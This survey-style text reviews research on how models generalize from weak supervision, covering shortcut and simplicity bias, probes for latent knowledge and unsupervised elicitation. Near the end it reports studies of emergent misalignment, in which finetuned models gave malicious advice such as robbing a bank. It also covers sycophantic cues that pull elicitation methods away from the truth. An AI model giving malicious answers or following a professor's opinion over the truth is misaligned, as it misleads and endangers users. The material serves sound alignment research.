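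A student that follows a surface cue can have the same accuracy as one that uses the right method. Suppose the cue gives the right answer on 700 of 1,000 hard yes-or-no questions. A student that always follows it scores 70%. A student that uses the right method, succeeds on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest also scores 70%. But on the 300 questions where the cue is wrong, the first student gets none right, while the second still gets about 70% if its ability doesn't depend on the cue.

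An experiment can therefore separate the two explanations by testing hard inputs on which the cue and the true answer conflict. A score far below chance suggests that the student relied on the cue, as it did for word overlap in the HANS sentences, whereas a student that lacks the ability should score near chance. Training the same model on correct labels for the hard inputs also shows whether it could have done the task. The ten-bin experiment did not include conflicting inputs, so it measures how transfer weakens but doesn't identify the cause.

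In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give conflicting answers to the same question, depending on a name in the prompt. They finetuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contained Bob. In Bob's addition problems, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. In his version of the sentence task also used in HANS, the answer depends on whether the second sentence has a negation word such as "not".

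The researchers then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is true. They trained them only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two often differ.

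Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels, recovering 75% of the gap between those two. So in these models, probes trained on easy labels usually followed the truth on harder questions, even when the model's own answer was wrong.

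The result depended on which layer the probe read. Probes trained on the same easy labels mostly matched the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. The researchers chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as at the best layer. This rule needs no labels for hard questions.

The setting favoured the probes in some ways. Finetuning had taught the models to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, so representing the truth was useful for their task. The labels also came from Alice, so the probes were never trained on data in which Bob's rule appeared correct. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, not whether it relies on a cue that matches the truth on easy inputs. Truth probes trained on easy cases can still fail when the new inputs contain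 a salient distractor.

### Good transfer for the wrong reason

High accuracy on hard questions can be just as misleading. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, and tested them on 69 changes between training and test data. Some changes were large, including six from easy to hard problems. Others made the right response conflict with features that usually accompany it, to reveal what the model had learned.

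They also estimated each model's capability on the new task by training it on that task. *Elicitation* is the model's accuracy on the new task after training on the original one, divided by this capability. A model trained on Python problems reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history. A model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another.

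Models trained on ordinary instructions did much worse on the tests with conflicting features. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. The models often preferred the disobedient response in such tests. They also favoured responses that imitated human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

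Lack of ability doesn't explain most of these failures, because capability was close to 100% on most tasks. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a rule that picks the response with the lower *perplexity*, meaning the one more predictable to the pretrained model. On the new tasks, the main model agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct labels only 66% of the time. But the model may not have learned exactly this rule, because its errors overlapped with the rule's errors only slightly more when the rule had worked well on the training data.

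Larger models did better on the large changes but, on average, no better on the tests with conflicting features. So an improvement on hard questions as models grow is not evidence that they have stopped using the wrong feature.

The researchers then collected 15 difficult changes into a benchmark, including two of the six easy-to-hard changes, one in general instructions and one in code. Even the best of the training methods they tried scored near or below chance on six of the 15. They had chosen the 15 partly because ordinary finetuning failed on them, so this proportion is little evidence of how often such failures happen.

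GENIES thus provides both checks, but mostly on easy problems. Naming an animal that barks is trivial, and the conflict comes from the offer of money. Unlike the √8 proof, the tests with hard problems didn't deliberately make a familiar appearance suggest a wrong answer.

### The same procedure in another form

Another way to isolate resemblance is to keep the underlying problem the same and change only how it looks. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* with planning problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to prepare a dish when some steps can happen at the same time.

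Suppose chopping vegetables takes 10 minutes, boiling water takes 5, and cooking takes 15 but can start only when both are done. The shortest possible time is 25 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Adding up all the times gives 30. Addition would be right for any plan without parallel steps, so easy plans like these could teach a student the wrong procedure.

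Lin and colleagues wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of numbered steps, and as input to a Python function. They trained models on one form and tested them on all three. They mainly used Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and tried four training methods, including imitation of worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Training on graphs or code alone did not reliably improve performance on problems in ordinary language, although the same procedure solves all three forms. Results for Llama and OLMo models were similar.

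The ordinary-language form is harder than the other two because a model has to extract the steps and their order before it can calculate anything. Even after training on ordinary language, the two smaller models often reached only about 50%. Some of the failure may therefore come from weak reading rather than from failing to recognise the same procedure.

Training on graphs still helped when training on ordinary language followed it. The next table shows the smallest model's accuracy, in percent, after reinforcement learning. The last column is for a test in African American Vernacular English.

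| Training | Ordinary language | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on ordinary language | 78.2 | 57.3 |
| 80 steps on ordinary language | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| 40 steps on ordinary language, then 40 on graphs | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 78.2 | 72.4 |

The first row suggests that the model learned something from the graphs that it could use only after it had also seen labels for problems in ordinary language. But the model lost 21 points when the dialect changed, compared with about 6 for GPT-4o, so its skill still depended heavily on the wording. Starting with symbolic problems also helped less on other tasks, raising accuracy from 38.5% to 43.5% in mathematics and making almost no difference in physics.

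If these results carry over to coverage expansion, a supervisor who can check only formal versions of a problem should not expect the labels to extend to informal versions on their own. Labelling some informal problems too may help more than labelling more formal ones. Lin and colleagues did not test larger models, which already do reasonably well on this kind of planning, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

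### Inputs with easy and hard patterns

Hard inputs can be labelled more reliably from easy ones if some inputs have features of both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which a weak model can learn, from hard patterns, which only a stronger model can learn. An *overlap point* contains both. The weak model labels it by its easy pattern, and a stronger model trained on that label can learn to associate the label with the hard pattern. The stronger model can then classify inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

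*Overlap density* measures how common such points are. Shin and colleagues prove that the benefit of weak-to-strong training depends on it, and give an algorithm that looks for overlap points and chooses data sources rich in them. Overlap points are similar to the covered neighbours in the theory of Lang and colleagues, since both connect uncovered inputs to a label.

A high density doesn't guarantee that the student learns the right hard pattern. Suppose someone applies the textbook proof to √4. The supervisor can reject the proof without reading it, because √4 is 2 and the conclusion is therefore false. The proof also contains the same false step as the one for √8, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The proof is an overlap point, with the false conclusion as its easy pattern and the false step as its hard one.

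A student could learn from this label that the step is unsafe, and so reject the proof for √8 too. But it could equally learn to reject the proof whenever the number is a perfect square. That pattern matches the labels by accident, because the supervisor can spot a false conclusion only when the number is a perfect square. The student would then fit every label and still accept the proof for √8.

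Adding faulty proofs for √9 and √16 would increase the overlap density without separating the two rules. A label for the proof for √12 would separate them, because 12 isn't a perfect square and the step still fails. But √12 is irrational, so the supervisor could supply that label only by noticing the false step.

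## Why networks prefer simple and available features

A student that learns to reject the textbook proof for perfect squares fits the same labels as one that learns to spot the false step. The covered inputs determine which rules fit, but not which of those rules the student learns. When a network starts from random weights, the rule it learns depends on three properties of the competing features.

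*Predictivity* is how often a feature predicts the right label. *Simplicity* describes the rule that turns the feature into a label, and a rule with one threshold is simpler than a rule with several. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. Suppose the colour of a large background and the colour of a small object predict the label equally well, each with one threshold. The two features are equally predictive and equally simple, but the background colour is more available because it fills more of the picture.

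Simplicity and availability can overlap, because a feature that is heavily distorted in the input is hard to extract and also requires a complicated rule. Researchers call standard training's tendency to find simple rules *simplicity bias*.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure a rule's complexity by counting the thresholds it needs. Each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is a feature that predicts the label. For a *linear* feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a *5-slab* feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the line, so separating them takes four thresholds.

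An image version of the experiment stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars and the other pairs ones with trucks. The digit is the simple feature, but the photograph is almost as predictive. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues find out which feature a trained network uses by randomising one part of the input at a time. They first swap the digits among the test pictures, leaving the photographs in place, so that a picture's digit no longer depends on its class. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network was getting nothing useful from the photographs. They then swap the photographs instead, and check the network's raw scores as well as its answers, because a small contribution from the photographs could change the scores without changing any answer.

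Networks of several types relied entirely on the simplest feature. In the most lopsided test, one linear feature competed with 249 complex "slab" features. Randomising all 249 had no effect on how well the network separated the classes, while randomising the linear feature reduced it to chance. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so lack of ability doesn't explain the reliance on the linear one. Four standard image networks also used only the simplest feature, which was the digits in their images.

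Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature that could give at most 95% accuracy with 7-slab features that were always right. The networks scored 94–95% on test data, and about 50% once the linear feature was randomised. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98% and nearly 100%. They had probably memorised many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, as in the explanation by Sagawa and colleagues, instead of using the 7-slab features. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not fix this.

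These networks also make high-confidence predictions when every complex feature contradicts the simple one. A filter that selects low-confidence predictions would therefore miss the uncovered inputs that a student like this gets wrong.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold beyond such data sets. Real features rarely differ so sharply in complexity, and most of these tests used features with no exceptions. The results show how strong the bias can be without establishing its typical strength.

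### Availability against predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied availability and predictivity separately. Each input was generated from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, whose signs predict the class. Each number follows a normal distribution centred on *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other. With a standard deviation of 1, the sign predicts the class correctly 90% of the time when *μ* = 1.28 and 85% when *μ* = 1.04.

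They then multiplied each number by a scale factor *a*, spread it over 100 input dimensions along a random direction, and added the two results. Raising *a* makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through several layers of a random network.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable here, because it carries information about the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier on an even grid of 900 test points. Let *A*ₛ be the share of points on which a model gives the answer that the shortcut alone would give, and *A*꜀ the corresponding share for the core feature. Their measure then amounts to

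$$\text{reliance} = |2A_s - 1| - |2A_c - 1|$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

For example, a network that matches the shortcut on 80% of points and the core feature on 70% has a reliance of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the best classifier matches them on 65% and 85%, its reliance is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6.

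When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was large enough relative to the core feature, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues studied one such case, in which the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature. The bias toward the shortcut grew as they added layers to the network. In a separate comparison, they changed only the *activation function*, the operation each unit applies to its total input. Networks with a curved or bent activation function had a larger bias than linear networks, whose units pass the total on unchanged.

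Size has a similar effect in pictures. In one test, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the class. A standard image network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on pictures where the bird and background conflicted.

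### Two features under gradient descent

A small calculation shows how scale affects learning. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and the model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both features always predict the label, but the first is three times as large, so *x*₁ = 3*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces half the squared error with a step size of 0.05.

At each step, a weight changes in proportion to its feature's size. After one step, *w*₁ is 0.15 and *w*₂ is 0.05. The first feature therefore contributes 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the output and the second contributes 0.05. The first contribution is nine times as large because the feature's size multiplies both the weight's change and the weight's effect on the output.

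The table shows the contributions over the course of training. In the last two columns, the large feature has the wrong sign on 10% of examples, while the small feature still has the right sign on all of them.

| Steps | Large feature, both always right | Small feature, both always right | Large feature, wrong on 10% | Small feature, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
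| 5 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If both features are always right, the network puts most of its weight on the larger one at the start of training, and this preference remains because the weights stop changing once the error reaches zero. The same happens to a student whose weak supervisor labels only inputs on which the two features agree. On an uncovered input where they conflict, the student follows the larger one.

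If the large feature has exceptions, it still dominates for the first 31 steps, and the model gets those exceptions wrong. The remaining error then slowly shifts weight to the small feature. The squared-error solution of a linear model doesn't depend on the scale of its features, so with enough training the initial preference disappears.

In the data Hermann and colleagues used, the two features sometimes disagreed, so the data contained evidence against the shortcut. This may explain why they found little bias in linear models. A nonlinear network, however, can reduce the remaining error by bending its decision boundary around individual exceptions, which may leave the shortcut in place.

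### The kernel analysis

Hermann and colleagues also analyse the bias mathematically, for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Training such a network approximates *kernel regression*, which predicts a new input's label from the training labels and a fixed function *k*(*x*, *x*′), called the kernel. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, so the student's similarity structure has an explicit formula in this case.

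A kernel's *eigenfunctions* are the basic patterns that make up its predictions. When the data has little spread within each class, a linear network has one such pattern, a weighted sum of the features. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, has two, one of them curved.

Next, they slightly rescale one feature in the formula for the trained predictor and calculate how closely the new predictor aligns with the old one. They count the network as more sensitive to whichever feature changes this alignment more when rescaled.

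In the linear network, rescaling only changes the size of the single pattern, so the alignment stays perfect. In the ReLU network, it changes the balance between the two patterns. The difference in sensitivity between features 1 and 2 then has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and *μ*. If a shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut's scale needs to be only about 1.24 times the core feature's (1.28/1.04) for the network to be more sensitive to the shortcut.

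That threshold gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The features first differ only in the ninth derivative of the alignment, and the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation.

The result for linear networks is also narrower than it sounds. In terms of the original hidden numbers, the single pattern gives each feature a weight proportional to *a*²*μ*, so a feature three times as large counts nine times as much, as in the gradient-descent example. The alignment measure doesn't detect this because changing the pattern's overall size doesn't change its shape.

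### Changing the preference

Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that much of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture, particularly ReLU units, and that a different activation function can change which features a network uses. This gives a reason to doubt that shortcut bias is inevitable in every nonlinear architecture.

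One experiment tests this by learning the activation function itself. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve the network's accuracy on validation data. The function can take almost any shape, because it consists of short line segments between about 50 adjustable points.

Teney and colleagues tested for shortcuts by combining MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, using all ten classes of each. In training, both the digit and the photograph predict the label. A network with ReLU units relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. They then learned one activation function that favoured the photographs and another that favoured the digits. Each function moved the network towards the intended feature, although the training images and basic architecture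 stayed the same.

This shows that the preferred feature isn't fixed, but it doesn't yet give users of weak supervision a remedy. Learning the function that favoured the photographs required validation pictures in which only the photographs predicted the label. A weak supervisor who skips conflicting inputs can't provide such pictures. The network also used the photographs less well than one trained on data where the digits were uninformative, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. Longer training helped in the linear example because the large feature sometimes predicted the wrong label, but here the digits always predicted the right one.

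Changes to the training method can also affect what a network learns. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained successive networks with a constraint meant to make each learn something different. The later networks carried more information about the CIFAR photographs in their middle layers. In language modelling, however, four ways of encouraging ensemble members to differ produced no clear gain over an ordinary ensemble on unfamiliar data.

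So training must favour some features, because it has to choose among the rules that fit the data, but it need not favour any particular one. The bias towards simple features still matters in practice because the activation functions that Teney and colleagues replaced are standard. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have this bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on small logical functions in which the bias was strong enough for researchers to construct noisy data sets that Transformers failed to learn.

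### Why simplicity often helps

The pseudolabels are compatible with every way of labelling the uncovered inputs, so a student with no preference among rules could only guess those labels. A preference for simple rules works well when the true rule is simple. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) summarises an influential argument by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. A random setting therefore tends to give a simple function. This would help explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data often generalise well.

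The experiments by Teney and colleagues support this for ordinary image classification. Learned activation functions brought little improvement there and often resembled GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. But a more complex function can work better on the same pictures if the task changes. When the network had to predict the class number as a quantity, a learned activation function raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, from 53.1% to 57.2%. Learned functions also helped on many tables of mixed data, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly.

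Simplicity bias can cause harm even without a spurious feature. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) trained a network on a task that combined an easy group of pictures with a hard group of equal size. The network had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. It eventually fitted the training examples of both groups perfectly, but the gap in test accuracy between the groups was larger than when a separate network learned each group. Balancing the number of labels may therefore not be enough to protect a group that is hard for the student to learn.

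### When it helps coverage expansion

How much data a student has also affects which rule it favours. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of describing the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule *p* has a fixed cost *L*(*p*), which is higher for complex rules, and an average excess cost *D*(*p*) for each label that it predicts imperfectly. With *N* labels, the ideal learner chooses the rule that minimises

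$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits plus 0.3 excess bits per label, and a rule based on the bird takes 400 bits plus 0.05 excess bits per label. A third rule, which also uses obscure details of each data source, takes 2,000 bits but no excess bits, because it predicts the labels as well as possible. The table gives the total number of bits for each rule.

| Labels | Background rule | Bird rule | Rule using source details |
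|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 425 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,600 | 650 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 2,900 | 2,000 |

The ideal learner uses the background up to 1,200 labels, the bird from there to 32,000, and the source details above that. With few labels, simplicity bias favours the shortcut. In the middle range, it protects against a complicated rule that might fail on data from a new source. Marty and colleagues report that, in a test with coloured digits and small watermarks, real networks used features in the order their theory predicted. In a real task, developers aren't given the complexity of each feature as they are in this example, so they can't easily use the theory to work out how many labels are enough.

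Under weak supervision, a network has reason to abandon an easy but wrong rule only if that rule causes extra loss on the covered inputs. If bird and background match in every covered picture, the background rule causes no extra loss and remains easier to learn than the bird rule, however many labels the supervisor adds. More labels help only if they include correctly labelled pictures where bird and background don't match.

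The same reasoning suggests that simplicity bias should help a student when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered or follow a complicated pattern. The bias then favors a simple true rule over one that reproduces the mistakes, at least until the student has a very large number of labels. By learning the true rule, the student can correct the mistakes and extend the rule to uncovered inputs. But if the mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as labelling every bird over water a waterbird, simplicity bias favors copying them.

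Which rule is simplest also depends on the features a student starts with. For the bag-of-words student, the simplest rule that fitted the pseudolabels used two keywords, but pretraining can make a very different rule easy to use.

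## How salience in a pretrained model steers generalization

A pretrained language model, unlike a network that starts from random weights, already represents many features of a text, such as its topic, tone and grammar, so training on a few labels mostly selects among them. *Salience* is how readily the model uses one of these features when the task doesn't determine which one to use.

Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to explain their weak-to-strong results. They suggested that a student can beat its supervisor when the task is salient to it, because the supervisor's labels then only need to identify a concept the student already has. In one test, they first trained the large model to generate the text of the reward-modelling examples, ignoring which answers people preferred. Students then recovered more of the gap. This evidence is indirect, since extra practice on the task's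 text could help for other reasons.

Salience can explain a failure only if someone measures it separately from that failure. Otherwise, saying that a student sorted birds by background because the background was salient just restates what the student did.

### Extractability and evidence

In the HANS test by McCoy and colleagues, BERT failed when word overlap suggested the wrong answer. Yet other researchers could read who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a model would not use information contained in its representations. They proposed that the feature a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence the training data provides against the spurious feature.

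They measure extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the value of a feature for each of, say, 1,000 sentences. You send the values in blocks, and before each block you train the model on the values already sent and use its predictions to compress the next ones. A value to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a value predicted at 50% takes 1 bit and one predicted at 90% takes about 0.15.

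Suppose the model reaches 90% confidence in a spurious feature after 100 sentences, guesses before that, and is always right afterwards. The total is about 237 bits. If it needs 600 sentences for the core feature, the total is about 661 bits. The relative extractability of the core feature is then

$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\text{MDL}(\text{core})} = \frac{237}{661} \approx 0.36$$

A ratio below 1 means that the core feature is the harder one to extract.

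Lovering and colleagues generated 20 sets of sentences for a model to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation word, which is the spurious feature. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains one but is ungrammatical. Each training set started with 2,000 examples in which the core and spurious features were either both present or both absent. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of them with counterexamples, which had only the spurious feature, and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the finetuned model became almost perfect.

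Models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model, and between −0.50 and −0.74 for three other models. BERT and T5 could learn every core feature in isolation, so their mistakes did not come from an inability to learn those features.

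When the core feature was the easier one, models tended to use it even without counterexamples. This case matters most for coverage expansion because a weak supervisor's labels often include no counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show a causal link. Their measure is also close to the outcome it is used to predict. They compute MDL by training the whole model, so it reflects finetuning as well as pretraining. For the core feature, they trained the model to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features, which a good final model also has to do. But they never measure extractability on ambiguous data, so a high extractability score doesn't by definition mean that the model will use that feature.

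Other work supports the role of pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) finetuned models on sentences in which a grammatical feature always appeared with a superficial one, such as "the" coming before "a". It concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical feature, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reported the same kind of bias in models finetuned with a reward instead of labels.

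A model can represent two features well and still be more likely to use one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network learned both an easy and a hard feature, but new classifiers trained on its representation relied on the easy one when both were highly predictive. The relative scale of a model's initial weights may also matter. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses simple linear networks, where this scale helps determine whether finetuning spreads weight over many features or concentrates it on a few.

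### A preference for poems about the sun

Some methods dispense with the weak supervisor and ask the model to label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs *internal coherence maximization*, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels *D* that scores highly on

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

*P*(*D*) measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant *α* sets their relative weight. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early in the search, some that lower it.

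Labels predict one another well when they all follow one concept that the model can recognise, so they can score well even if that concept isn't the intended one. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to arithmetic problems, the labels worked as well as true ones, presumably because the model already had a usable concept of correctness.

Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and declared that one the better poem. They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

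A language model can easily detect the word "sun", so this feature would probably be highly extractable by the MDL measure. The model failed because nothing connected the word with the quality of a poem. No method could have inferred this preference without labels, so the test illustrates a limit but can't show how salience varies between models or tasks. A few labelled pairs might have been enough to reveal the rule.

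### Distractors that outweigh the truth

A more worrying case arises when the intended concept is available but another one is more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in its pretrained form. Every method had to decide whether a claim was true without writing out any reasoning. The methods fall into four groups:

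- **Prompting.** The model answers with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples that carry its own earlier answers. The last method, *bootstrapped* prompting, repeats the labelling several times.
- **Unsupervised probes.** A probe reads the model's activations after "true" or "false" (or "yes" or "no") follows a claim. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Another method, PCA, takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most.
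- **A probe trained on easy labels.** It learns from true and false statements that one number is larger than another, and then has to judge harder claims.
- **Combinations.** One probe uses the CCS objective and the easy labels together. Ensembles combine 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by their accuracy on the easy statements.

CCS shows why distractors are a problem. A truth score should reverse between a claim and its denial, but so should a score for "a professor agrees with this", so CCS can't tell the two scores apart by their consistency.

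The first experiment used arithmetic word problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues picked one solution at random and marked it with a cue. In the *sycophancy* version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer. In the other versions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or was written in the past or future tense. A method that always followed the cue would be right half the time.

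The researchers then used data with two competing natural features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. Civil Comments contains online comments labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

| Prompt asks for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | Professor's answer | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
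| The correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| The correct solution | Changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political leaning | Factual correctness | All methods followed political leaning more |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | All except PCA ensembles still followed political leaning more |
| Toxicity | Sexual explicitness | Performance was high |
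| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |

The probe trained on easy labels had the same problem. Its labels were correct, but political leaning plays no part in comparing two numbers, so those labels didn't train the probe to ignore political leaning. Adding more sets of easy statements made little difference in a preliminary test on the arithmetic problems. Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results with such probes in a test where the signal competing with the truth was the model's own output.

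Ensembles helped with some distractors, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried an earlier remedy that groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, but it did not appreciably improve results on the sycophancy test. In another experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter model and mixed arithmetic with political opinions, CCS separated the examples by source data set.

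These results may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". They did not test finetuning or any weak-to-strong method, so it is unknown how far a student trained on pseudolabels would follow the same distractors.

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's answer caused the largest drop because it was the most salient cue, but they did not measure salience separately. Another explanation is that a professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is normally evidence about which answer is right. A method that uses the professor's answer may still be selecting answers by how likely they are to be true, but giving one piece of evidence too much weight.

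This explanation works less well for LIAR, because political leaning did not help the methods predict factual correctness there. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether many of the statements are true, but that alone would make its answers random rather than aligned with political leaning.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Finetuning can also spread a narrow lesson along a broad concept that the model already has. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they found the effect in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6%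 of answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

The training data fits at least two rules. A model could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or to behave maliciously in general. Questions about politics or money are uncovered inputs because no example includes one, so the labels don't determine which rule applies to them.

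Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect extends well beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 questions chosen to reveal misalignment. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

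Rewarding another model, o3-mini, for bad answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the broad behaviour is probably easy to specify using representations the model already has.

If a weak supervisor makes systematic errors, the model it trains could learn more than those errors. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the training answers were wrong, whereas with code it took 75%.

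The broad concept can be harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues, who call the wider phenomenon *weird generalization*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then wrote as if it were living in the 19th century, even on other subjects. The effect was much weaker in open models, and Clarke and colleagues found that its strength also depends on the other examples in the training data.

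### Why the broad rule wins

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to *personas*, the characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into millions of separate features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the finetuned models less misaligned. On this account, training strengthens the persona because doing so makes the bad advice more likely, and this also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely.

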